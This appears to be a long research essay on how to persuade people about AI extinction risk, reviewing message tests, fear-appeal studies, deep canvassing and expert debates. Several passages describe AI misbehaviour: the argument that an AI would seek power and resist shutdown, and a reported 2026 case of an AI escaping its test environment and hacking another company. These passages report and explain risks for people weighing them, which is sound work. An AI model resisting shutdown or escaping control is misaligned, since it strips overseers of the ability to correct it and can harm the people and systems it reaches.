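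Trippenbach and colleagues gave three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death; they underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic; and they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledged that they had borrowed these ideas from other fields and had no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

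They ran a message test on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 people in the United States. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the strongest and weakest of four randomly selected messages each time. To "mobilise" someone meant to make them feel more likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. The test did not record whether anyone did either.

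Messages about jobs scored best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored worst. They ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, and their best result was fourth of six themes, among people aged 18 to 24.

We can be fairly confident that Americans in late 2025 found jobs and children more pressing than extinction, but it is less clear that they would act on those concerns. Participants had to rank the messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six would work. There was no control group, so we can't tell whether the extinction messages moved people a little, or whether the jobs messages moved anyone at all. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a bad sign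 for the winning theme, because the researchers cared about whether people would act.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. The mental health theme did badly mainly because of one message, in which a person said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People chose the other mental health messages as strongest about as often as weakest. A different message about extinction might have changed that theme's score too, though probably not enough to match the jobs theme.

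The results of a separate study from the same month also count against leading with extinction, but they support different alternatives. In *What concerns people about AI?*, a report for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans how much each of 16 possible problems concerned them. Superintelligence came 13th, though the average answer was still above "somewhat concerned". Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control took the top three places, and jobs came fourth. Relationships with AI companions came 15th, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues had recommended children and relationships as one of their two main themes. These findings are not directly comparable, because a question about adults falling in love with chatbots will not worry a parent in the same way as one about a child. Even so, the two studies leave open what a campaigner should talk about instead of extinction.

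Travis M. also tested whether detail helps. Half the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half also saw a longer description with examples. The examples for superintelligence were a billion AIs working together, each smarter than any human, and an AI that takes over every resource on Earth because someone told it to make as much money as possible. Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Vivid detail clearly didn't transform people's views, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the effect on any one problem could be quite different from the average.

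Campaigners still have a reasonable case for stating the extinction claim plainly, because listeners with other worries may support different policies. A campaigner who thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone may want governments to stop companies from building it. A listener worried about jobs has no particular reason to support that, and might ask for retraining or unemployment benefits instead. A listener worried about children might ask for age limits on chatbots.

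Trippenbach and colleagues recognised this problem. They hoped that lawmakers responding to nearer harms would introduce safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, and that these would also reduce catastrophic risk. They compared this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment". They also warned that a campaign could stall after winning something symbolic. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the rules people would demand for everyday reasons are close to the rules that would prevent a catastrophe. Leading with jobs looks sensible if ordinary testing and audits would be enough, but if only an international halt would be enough, somebody has to explain why a halt is needed.

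A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs is hiding the real reason for the campaign, and may lose people's trust when they find out. This doesn't apply to someone who really is worried about both. Neither message test measured trust, so the size of the risk is unknown.

A ranking also reflects what people care about now, so an unfamiliar danger will usually rank low. Explaining the danger is meant to change that. After Soares made the extinction case at length at Harvard, Kestin and Soares found that the audience's median estimate of the risk was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. The audience was self-selected, so the result doesn't refute Trippenbach and colleagues, who think people able to engage with the extinction argument are unusual.

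Research suggests that campaigners may be able to combine the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August, in which people turned a dial up or down to show their reactions as they listened. The first script supported the claim of catastrophic risk by citing warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's AI had broken into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. The researchers reported that catastrophic risk no longer seemed like conjecture to participants.

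Engagious recommended starting with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing the break-in, then catastrophe, and ending with specific regulations. The second script also admitted that the subject sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, apparently without dismissing the danger. This is more consistent with Alexander's view that Skynet is a usable comparison than with the fear that mentioning it makes the speaker look foolish.

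The findings are more useful as a source of ideas than as a measurement. The summary gives no scores or group sizes, and the researchers changed several parts of the script at once. For example, they replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanising, because users didn't think AI was making them dumber. Some of the improvement may have come from these other changes.

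In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June, similarly found that most supported measures to make AI safe to deploy, and preferred these to a ban or to leaving companies alone. Campaigners may therefore not need to mention extinction to win support for ordinary safety rules, though they probably do need to mention it to win support for a ban.

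### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm by distracting from problems AI is already causing. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls this the Distraction Argument, and names the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former politician Nick Clegg among the critics of the existential risk narrative. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made the argument when it urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

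Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the prose similar across topics.

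Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
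|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made existential harm seem more possible, but there was little sign that they distracted people from present harms. Most ratings of present harms rose slightly or hardly changed. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed significance after adjustment and was not reproduced in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, participants also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

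The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes these results as an example of a general rule that making people worry about one danger from AI tends to make them worry about others. Consistent with this, people in Travis M.'s survey who worried more about any one of the 16 problems also tended to worry more about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. This correlation could simply mean that some people are generally more worried than others, so the experiments are better evidence.

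These studies can't rule out another part of the objection, which is that extinction stories might crowd out other problems for legislators with limited time, newspapers with limited space and funders with limited money. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi show that the public can take extinction more seriously without caring less about present harms, at least shortly after reading a few headlines.

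Their results are also evidence against the stronger claims about psychological barriers. Five headlines made existential harm seem more possible, which should not have happened if most people automatically rejected messages about extinction.

### Fear and something to do about it

A message about extinction is a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a danger. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mainly to find out whether frightening people about disease or smoking makes them behave more safely. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes a widely used theory, the extended parallel process model, in which a frightened person either tries to control the danger by doing what the message recommends or tries to control the fear by resisting the message.

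In theory, which of these happens depends on whether people believe that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Smokers who hear about lung cancer should try to quit if they believe that quitting helps and that they can do it. If they believe neither, they may decide that the statistics are exaggerated. The LessWrong member's friend, who was terrified of AI and then chose to forget the conversation because one person could do so little, behaved much as the theory predicts.

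*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw the more frightening message scored higher on these outcomes than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was 0.43 standard deviations when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't.

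Leaving out such a statement weakened the message, but the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples tested this. Messages that asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, worked better (0.43) than those that asked people to keep doing something (0.21).

Trippenbach and colleagues based their claim that people shut out reminders of death on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested three predictions from the theory about when mentioning death should make a fear appeal more or less effective, and found support for none of them. These predictions were narrower than the claim about AI, and some of the groups were very small. But 89 of the 248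 studies used messages that mentioned death, and the overall record gives little reason to think that merely mentioning it ruins a message.

Other researchers are less optimistic about fear. In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok analysed the six experiments they found that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. Six studies are not many, but measuring behaviour matters because attitudes are easier to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and the frightening version made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

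A fear appeal can also tell people that the recommended action works, that they are able to take it, or both. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two messages separately across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, looking only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they explained that the action works, and 0.18 when they did not say whether it works. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no detectable difference.

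About 80% of those messages were about health, where the comparison with AI is weakest. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, whatever other people do, but nobody can protect themselves individually against superintelligence. A letter to a politician helps only if many others write too, the politician acts, and the resulting policy works.

The category closest to AI risk in this research is messages about the environment and society, where results disagree. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 from 13 samples, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Bigsby and Albarracín found 0.06 from 11 comparisons, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The results may differ because Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes, and fear might change what people think about a shared danger more than what they do. That is a guess from a few studies, but it matches the climate experiments in which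 messages raised policy support without increasing action.

The general lesson probably carries over to AI. Someone who frightens a listener about AI should also describe a response that could work and explain how one person's action contributes to it. Most of the explanation should be about why the policy would reduce the danger, since assurances that writing a letter is easy seem to add little. The explainer also has to believe what they say, so someone who thinks a treaty has a 10% chance of success shouldn't promise that signing a petition will save the world.

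### One explanation written two ways

The two passages below are invented examples for a newcomer. The first leads with the extinction argument, while the second leads with a recent event and asks for more modest rules. Bracketed numbers mark each point where the listener has to accept something new.

> Several companies are trying to build AI that beats people at almost every kind of thinking, and they could succeed within years (1). They train it and check how it behaves rather than writing its goals by hand, so it may end up pursuing something they never intended (2). Whatever it pursued, it would be more likely to succeed with more money and computers, and less likely if somebody switched it off, so it would have a reason to gather power and stop us from interfering (3). If it were much better at planning than we are, it would probably win (4), and what it did next could kill everyone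 (5). One company can't solve this by stopping, because its rivals would carry on. Governments could agree to ban building such a system until there is good evidence that it's safe, and inspect the large data centres needed to build one (6). They're more likely to do it if voters ask, which you can do by writing to your representative.

> Companies now let AI systems work on their own, writing software and using other computers. In July 2026, AI that OpenAI was testing got out of its closed test environment and hacked into another company (1). New systems are better at planning, and businesses are giving them more to do (2). The next failure could happen in a hospital network or a power grid, and be much harder to stop (3). The companies can't yet guarantee that their systems will stay under control (4). Outside experts should test the most powerful AI the way regulators check a new aircraft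 before it carries passengers (5). Companies should also have to report incidents and be able to shut their systems down (5). Lawmakers can require all of this, so please write to your representative.

| Step | Extinction first | Recent event first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI could surpass people at nearly everything, and soon | One reported incident happened as described |
| 2 | Training can produce goals that nobody chose | AI is becoming more capable and taking on more work |
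| 3 | Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power and avoid shutdown | A similar failure could do far more damage |
| 4 | People would lose to a much better planner | Developers can't guarantee control |
| 5 | Losing could mean extinction | Testing, reporting and an off switch would help |
| 6 | Governments could agree on a ban and enforce it | |

The first version leaves out the claim that AI would become superintelligent within a year, which Alexander's readers doubted most and which isn't necessary to the argument. But the third step is likely to be new to most people, and a listener who misses it may wonder why a machine would care about power. Someone explaining in person could stop there and give an example: a manager told to raise sales will ask for a bigger budget, and so will one told to cut pollution, because money helps with both.

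The second version requires listeners to accept much less, since most people already believe that computers are getting better and that companies make mistakes. But it depends heavily on one incident, so a listener who later hears a more reassuring account of that incident may discount the rest. It also never mentions extinction, so someone could agree with every sentence and conclude that AI needs the same sort of regulation as aircraft.

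The two versions have different implications for an off switch, one of the policies that Engagious recommended. An off switch makes good sense for the failures in the second version. But if the third step of the first version is right, a sufficiently capable AI would have a reason to stop anyone from using it. A listener who has heard only the second version would have no reason to notice this problem.

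A speaker with more time could give the second version and then add the second and third steps of the first, which is close to the order Engagious recommended. A researcher comparing the two versions should ask about support for an international ban as well as for safety testing, because the second version could easily win more support for testing but less for the ban.

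## Persuading one person in conversation

Political scientists have tested face-to-face persuasion on thousands of doorsteps and often found no effect, although conversation ought to persuade people better than a message. Someone explaining AI risk in person can go back to whichever step the listener doubts.

### When canvassing works

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field studies of American campaigns with nine new ones they ran with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. In most of the nine, people first filled in what looked like an unrelated survey. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and gave some a persuasive message and others a placebo message. The follow-up surveys went only to people who had answered the door, so people who were out could not distort the comparison.

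The table gives the average change in support for the campaign's side, in percentage points.

| Setting | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, conversation or phone call in the last two months | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, mail or advertising in the last two months | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured straight away | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
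| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Close to a general election, the best estimate is that personal contact wins about one extra vote for every 170 people contacted, and the true effect could easily be zero. The estimated effect of mail and advertising was about as small. The uncertainty intervals for the two estimates overlap so much that there is no real evidence that talking to voters works better than mail or advertising.

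Working America's canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. This failed, which is discouraging because a thoughtful person would explain AI risk in much the same way.

The same organisation did much better elsewhere. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, its canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In a special election in Washington state, they raised support by six points, but most of that gain had disappeared by the time voters had cast their ballots. In Ohio, conversations in late August and early September 2016 raised support for a Senate candidate by about six points at first, but had no effect on support by election day.

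Kalla and Broockman explained the pattern by arguing that, by the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard most of the arguments they will remember and can use the candidates' parties to decide how to vote. Voters in a primary or on a ballot measure have no party label to guide them, so new information can matter more. Of the 23 estimates for ballot measures, 12 come from a single study of mail, so that evidence is less broad than it looks.

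In *Hear This*, the columnist George Monbiot (2026) argued that the zero result is due to campaigns' useless methods and is no evidence about whether voters can change their minds. The studies could only test what campaigns did, and Kalla and Broockman did not rule out that better messages might work. But bad technique can't be the whole explanation, because the organisation that failed in the 2016 general election had succeeded in Philadelphia.

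Campaigns can also win more votes per conversation by choosing whom to talk to. Working America ran early experiments to find groups of voters who responded, then sent its canvassers to them. Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. This estimate is less reliable than the others because the voters canvassers reached within those groups were not chosen at random.

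AI risk resembles a ballot measure more than a general election, because most people haven't heard the arguments many times and can't yet rely on their party's position. That is a reason to expect conversations about AI to have a larger effect than the 0.58 points in the table, though the effect would likely be smaller if the parties took opposite sides.

### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgmental doorstep conversation in which canvasser and voter exchange personal experiences. ("Long" is relative, since most last about ten minutes.) The Los Angeles LGBT Center developed it after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. A later version about unauthorized immigrants went like this:

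1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks what the voter thinks about a policy, and asks what considerations the voter sees on each side.
2. The canvasser tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are one.
3. The canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion when they really needed it. If the voter says something hostile about immigrants, the canvasser stays curious and does not criticise.
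4. The canvasser asks questions that help the voter connect the stories, hoping that the voter will draw the conclusion aloud.
5. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions and explains why they support the policy.
6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

The last question is meant to persuade people by having them rehearse any change in their views. Their answers would be poor evidence that the conversation worked, for the reasons Graham and Coppock gave.

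The first famous evidence for the method was false. In 2014 *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and the political scientist Donald Green. It reported that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser made people feel much warmer towards gay people, and that the change lasted more than a year.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the paper and planned to extend it. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) reports that, while studying the data, the two noticed that people's answers barely varied from one survey to the next, far less than in any similar survey they had seen. They put their doubts aside and started a pilot on 6 May 2015, but far fewer people agreed to take part than LaCour had reported. On 15 May they called the survey firm they believed had done the original work, hoping to copy its procedures. The firm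 had never heard of the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and said it could not have done much of what the paper described.

Broockman and Kalla re-examined the data that day, and the statistician Peter Aronow joined them the next. The starting opinions, supposedly from two separate groups in Los Angeles County, were statistically indistinguishable from those in a 2012 national survey. The later opinions looked like the starting ones with random noise added. People tend to pick round numbers such as 50 on a 0–100 scale, and this habit appeared in the first survey but in none of the later ones. Green saw the report on 17 May and two days later asked *Science* to retract the paper.

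PBS reported that LaCour denied the accusations but said the original data had been destroyed, and that *Science* retracted the paper on 28 May. Bartlett (2015) reported in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* that LaCour also admitted that $793,000 in research grants he had claimed did not exist.

Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own experiment in Miami, on prejudice against transgender people. In June 2015, 56 canvassers visited voters and either held a deep canvassing conversation or talked about recycling. The study followed the 501 people who came to the door. On a 0–100 scale of warmth towards transgender people, the deep canvassing group ended about 10 points higher than the recycling group, and the difference was still there three months later. Deep canvassing worked whether or not the canvasser was transgender. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) described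 the finding as support for the retracted paper's claims.

The two groups did not differ in their support for a law against discrimination after three days or three weeks. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question at six weeks. The deep canvassing group was then more supportive by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Researchers who measure the effect of a conversation about AI could run into the same problem if they ask about "superintelligence" without defining it.

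The researchers also showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained, and by three months the effect of the advertisement had worn off. The evidence for this lasting gap is weaker than for the change in warmth, since the gap would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-sided test. Still, the result contrasts with the campaign conversations in Ohio, which had no detectable effect by election day.

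### Stories, arguments and listening

The Miami conversations combined stories, arguments, definitions and a sympathetic listener, so the experiment could not show which of these mattered. Kalla and Broockman (2019) began to separate their effects in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. They ran three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters.

The first experiment was about unauthorized immigrants. Some voters had the full conversation, others had the same conversation without the exchange of stories, and the rest had a brief chat about something else. The second and third were about transgender people. One tested a video of other people's stories, with and without an exchange between canvasser and voter, and the other held the exchange by telephone. The effects below are in standard deviations.

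| Conversation | Everyone who answered | People who entered the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, full conversation | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigration, stories and arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Immigration, arguments only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, video and own stories | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, video stories only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, own stories by phone | 0.04 | 0.08 |

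Arguments alone had no detectable effect on views about immigration. Adding stories changed views slightly, and the change lasted at least four months. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The share of inclusive policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The later studies were much larger than the one in Miami and found effects at most about half as big, so the 10-point result is probably a poor guide for new campaigns.

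The conversations with stories lasted 11 minutes on average and those without lasted five, so the extra time could explain some of the difference in their effects. Kalla and Broockman thought this unlikely, because longer conversations did no better in the second experiment. They also pointed out that lengthening the shorter conversations with more arguments would have created a different problem, since those arguments might have been worse than the stories.

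The video result matters more for the choice between conversation and mass media. Canvassers who showed a video of other people's stories did as well as canvassers who also exchanged their own. Canvassers still had to knock on doors and talk to people, so this doesn't prove that the video would work online. But it suggests that exchanging personal stories, which seems the most distinctively human part of deep canvassing, may not be necessary.

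Later experiments also cast doubt on whether listening makes these conversations more persuasive. In *Listen for a change?*, 1,485 Americans discussed immigration with trained canvassers in video calls of about ten minutes. The experiment randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened carefully and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and both changes were still present five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the subject, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

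This result will surprise anyone who believes that people change their minds once they feel heard. It is easier to understand with Petty and Cacioppo's theory, in which thinking harder about a message makes listeners more persuaded only if their thoughts are favourable. Listening may still be worthwhile, because a speaker who doesn't listen won't learn what the other person doubts, and a friend who feels lectured may not want to talk about AI again.

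The best-supported technique is telling a story about a person in the group under discussion. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) separated three uses of stories. Their evidence also favoured "perspective-getting", in which the listener hears about the experience of someone from the group.

### Why AI risk is a different problem

Deep canvassing changes how people feel about a group, and its stories work partly because listeners can sympathize with someone in them. No one can speak from experience about a superintelligence killing everyone. A speaker could talk about losing a job to AI, or about a relative who became attached to a chatbot, but those stories are about other dangers.

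The arguments about AI are also less familiar than those about immigration. Most Americans have a view on immigration and have heard the main arguments, so a canvasser who repeats them adds little, but many people have never heard why an AI might seek power. Kalla and Broockman argue that in elections, it is new considerations that can still persuade people. If so, arguments about AI may work even though arguments about immigration failed. The Harvard audience provides weak evidence for this, because people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their views more than average.

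*Book Review*, a LessWrong review of David McRaney's *How Minds Change*, proposes that people worried about AI learn from deep canvassing and similar methods. It quotes McRaney's advice to use deep canvassing for attitudes, such as whether someone is a bad person, and street epistemology for factual questions, such as whether ghosts exist. In street epistemology, the questioner asks how confident someone is in a belief and why they aren't more or less confident, then repeats the reasons back and lets them examine whether those reasons hold up.

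Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is mostly a factual question, so street epistemology looks like a better match than deep canvassing. But the experiments that the review cites support deep canvassing, and later experiments suggest that most of its effect comes from the stories. Street epistemology keeps the questions and the listening but leaves out the stories, so while its fit with AI risk is plausible, the Miami result is not evidence for it.

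The reviewer also likes these methods because they favour the truth. Someone who asks for another person's reasons has to hear them, and might change their own mind. This is a good argument for asking questions but a weaker one for telling stories, which Kalla and Broockman thought persuasive partly because people find a story harder to argue with and approach it less critically. A vivid account of a fictional takeover could frighten a listener whether or not anything like it is likely. A story about a real event is safer, since the listener can check that it happened and ask how much follows from it.

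### Interviews with AI researchers

The most informative set of conversations about AI risk itself took place in February and March 2022, when the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 people who worked on AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when very advanced AI might arrive and what each person thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers meant, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

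The researchers were split on both arguments, and their objections varied so much that one prepared answer would not have addressed most of them. Some expected ordinary development to solve the problem or testing to catch it. Others said that people have conflicting goals too, that a system doesn't have to match human wishes perfectly, or that nobody would build one with an objective that causes trouble. Many assumed that somebody else was already dealing with the problem.

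Five to six months later, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for one conversation, but they are self-reported and there was no comparison group. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs also isn't the same as making them more worried. When Gates asked people whether they had changed their minds during the interview, 24 of the 58 who answered said yes, but this result is biased because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

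The transcripts provide a small check that doesn't depend on people's memories. Thirty researchers said at some point that very advanced AI would never arrive, but nine of them also gave a date for it. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the researchers gave the date after saying never. Some may have changed their minds, while others may only have been answering a hypothetical question. Researchers who had not thought about such dates before also seemed more willing to revise them.

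The interviews show that an hour of conversation can hold the attention of busy specialists, 95% of whom replied when Gates's team contacted them again. They can't show that conversation did better than an essay would have. The participants were also unrepresentative of the general public in 2022, since 76% had already heard of AI safety and they could discuss training methods unfamiliar to most people. Gates found that researchers preferred technical material by other researchers to philosophical material, but newcomers would probably want the opposite.

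### Weeks of argument between informed people

Long, careful discussion was not enough to settle disagreements about AI risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting in four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported that participants exchanged millions of words but hardly converged, and that they disagreed most about AI.

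The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a more intensive study in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

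The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason they changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. Both also thought that AI able to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking would probably exist by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. They differed over what would follow. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, and the sceptics around 2450. The sceptics thought AI was less likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction, expected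 killing everyone to remain difficult, and had more faith in society's response.

These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments as a guide to the future, and were more willing to change their minds if someone demonstrated a dangerous ability in a real system.

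Participants looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether the testing organisation METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average. Part of the reason is that the two sides would already be closer if one event by 2030 could be expected to bring them together.

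One commenter on the institute's summary argued that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than pointing out that nothing like it has happened before. Another agreed that this was probably why the worried group relied on long arguments, but still took the result as a strong sign that the argument for AI risk isn't good enough, because it had not persuaded superforecasters, who had a good record of predicting events and little to lose by changing their minds. Both points have some merit. The result should reduce confidence in the argument somewhat, but a good record on short-term questions is weaker evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented event decades away.

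In other fields, academics who collaborate with their opponents also tend to keep their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. So the stalemate over AI doesn't necessarily mean that AI risk is uniquely unpersuasive.

It is also weaker evidence about lay listeners than it first appears. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and most had already heard the arguments. Someone hearing for the first time that an AI might resist being switched off has more to learn from ten minutes of conversation than a superforecaster has from an eightieth hour. Each side had only 11 people, so its median could shift if one or two people near the middle changed their minds. The discussions took place in spring 2023, so they can't show how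 the same sceptics would react to the events of 2026.

The project's sceptics understood the argument and still put the risk at about one in 1,000, which undermines the common assumption that any layperson who understands the argument will accept it. When a lay listener can repeat the argument correctly but remains unconvinced, inferential distance no longer explains the disagreement well, and repeating the steps is unlikely to help.

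### A conversation in order

None of the studies above tested a complete method for talking to laypeople about AI risk. The sequence below combines parts that researchers have tested on other subjects with parts that are only reasonable guesses.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the person's view | Partly tested | Both deep canvassing and the failed election scripts began this way. Careful listening improved opinions of the speaker but did not add to persuasion |
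| Find the step they doubt | Inference | Gates's researchers and the institute's two groups had different doubts, but neither project tested whether finding them helps |
| Answer that step | Partly tested | Arguments alone failed on immigration. Essays and a talk raised concern about AI, but did not adapt to each person |
| Concede uncertainty | Partly tested | Miami canvassers showed a video with arguments on both sides and still persuaded people. Counterarguments seemed to lower estimates in the AI Impacts polls |
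| Agree what would change either mind | Inference | The institute's participants did this at length and barely converged |

Suppose a speaker's friend thinks fears about AI are overblown. Before explaining anything, the speaker asks how likely the friend thinks a catastrophe is, and why, and the friend says about 5%. McRaney's reviewer treats a confidence rating at either end of the scale as a warning that the person feels threatened. That may be good advice about religion or politics, but someone who gives a very low probability of extinction may be comfortable, as the superforecasters presumably were.

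Next, the speaker asks about each step separately. The friend thinks there is an 80% chance that machines will surpass people this century, a 10% chance that such machines would then pursue goals nobody intended, and a 60% chance that people would be unable to stop them if they did. The product is 4.8%, which fits the friend's first answer. If discussing progress in AI raises the first figure to 95%, the product rises to only 5.7%. Raising the second figure to 30% instead would bring it to 14.4%. The second step is therefore the one to discuss, although it may also be where the friend is hardest to persuade.

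The friend explains that software does what people program it to do. The speaker answers only that point, explaining that companies train these systems instead of programming their goals directly. The speaker might also mention the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a real case of AI doing something that the company testing it had not wanted. The institute's sceptics responded more to demonstrations than to theory, and a real incident is also the closest equivalent in AI risk to the stories used in deep canvassing. Then the speaker asks whether this answers the friend's doubt and listens to the reply.

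The friend may accept that AI can behave in ways nobody planned but point out that hacking a company is a long way from killing everyone. The speaker should agree, because that's true and the speaker never claimed that catastrophe is certain. One incident doesn't show what goals a much more capable system would have, and well-informed people disagree about that. Admitting this may make the friend less likely to agree in the short run, but a friend who later discovers that experts disagree will have less reason to feel misled.

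Finally, each of them names something that would change their mind. The friend would worry more if an AI used in ordinary work tried to stop people from shutting it down. The speaker would worry less if AI became far more capable over several years and outside testers kept looking for that behaviour without finding it. Both answers should be specific enough to check. The speaker's answer also has to be sincere, since a speaker who can't think of anything that would reduce their own worry is asking the friend to risk being wrong without taking the same risk.

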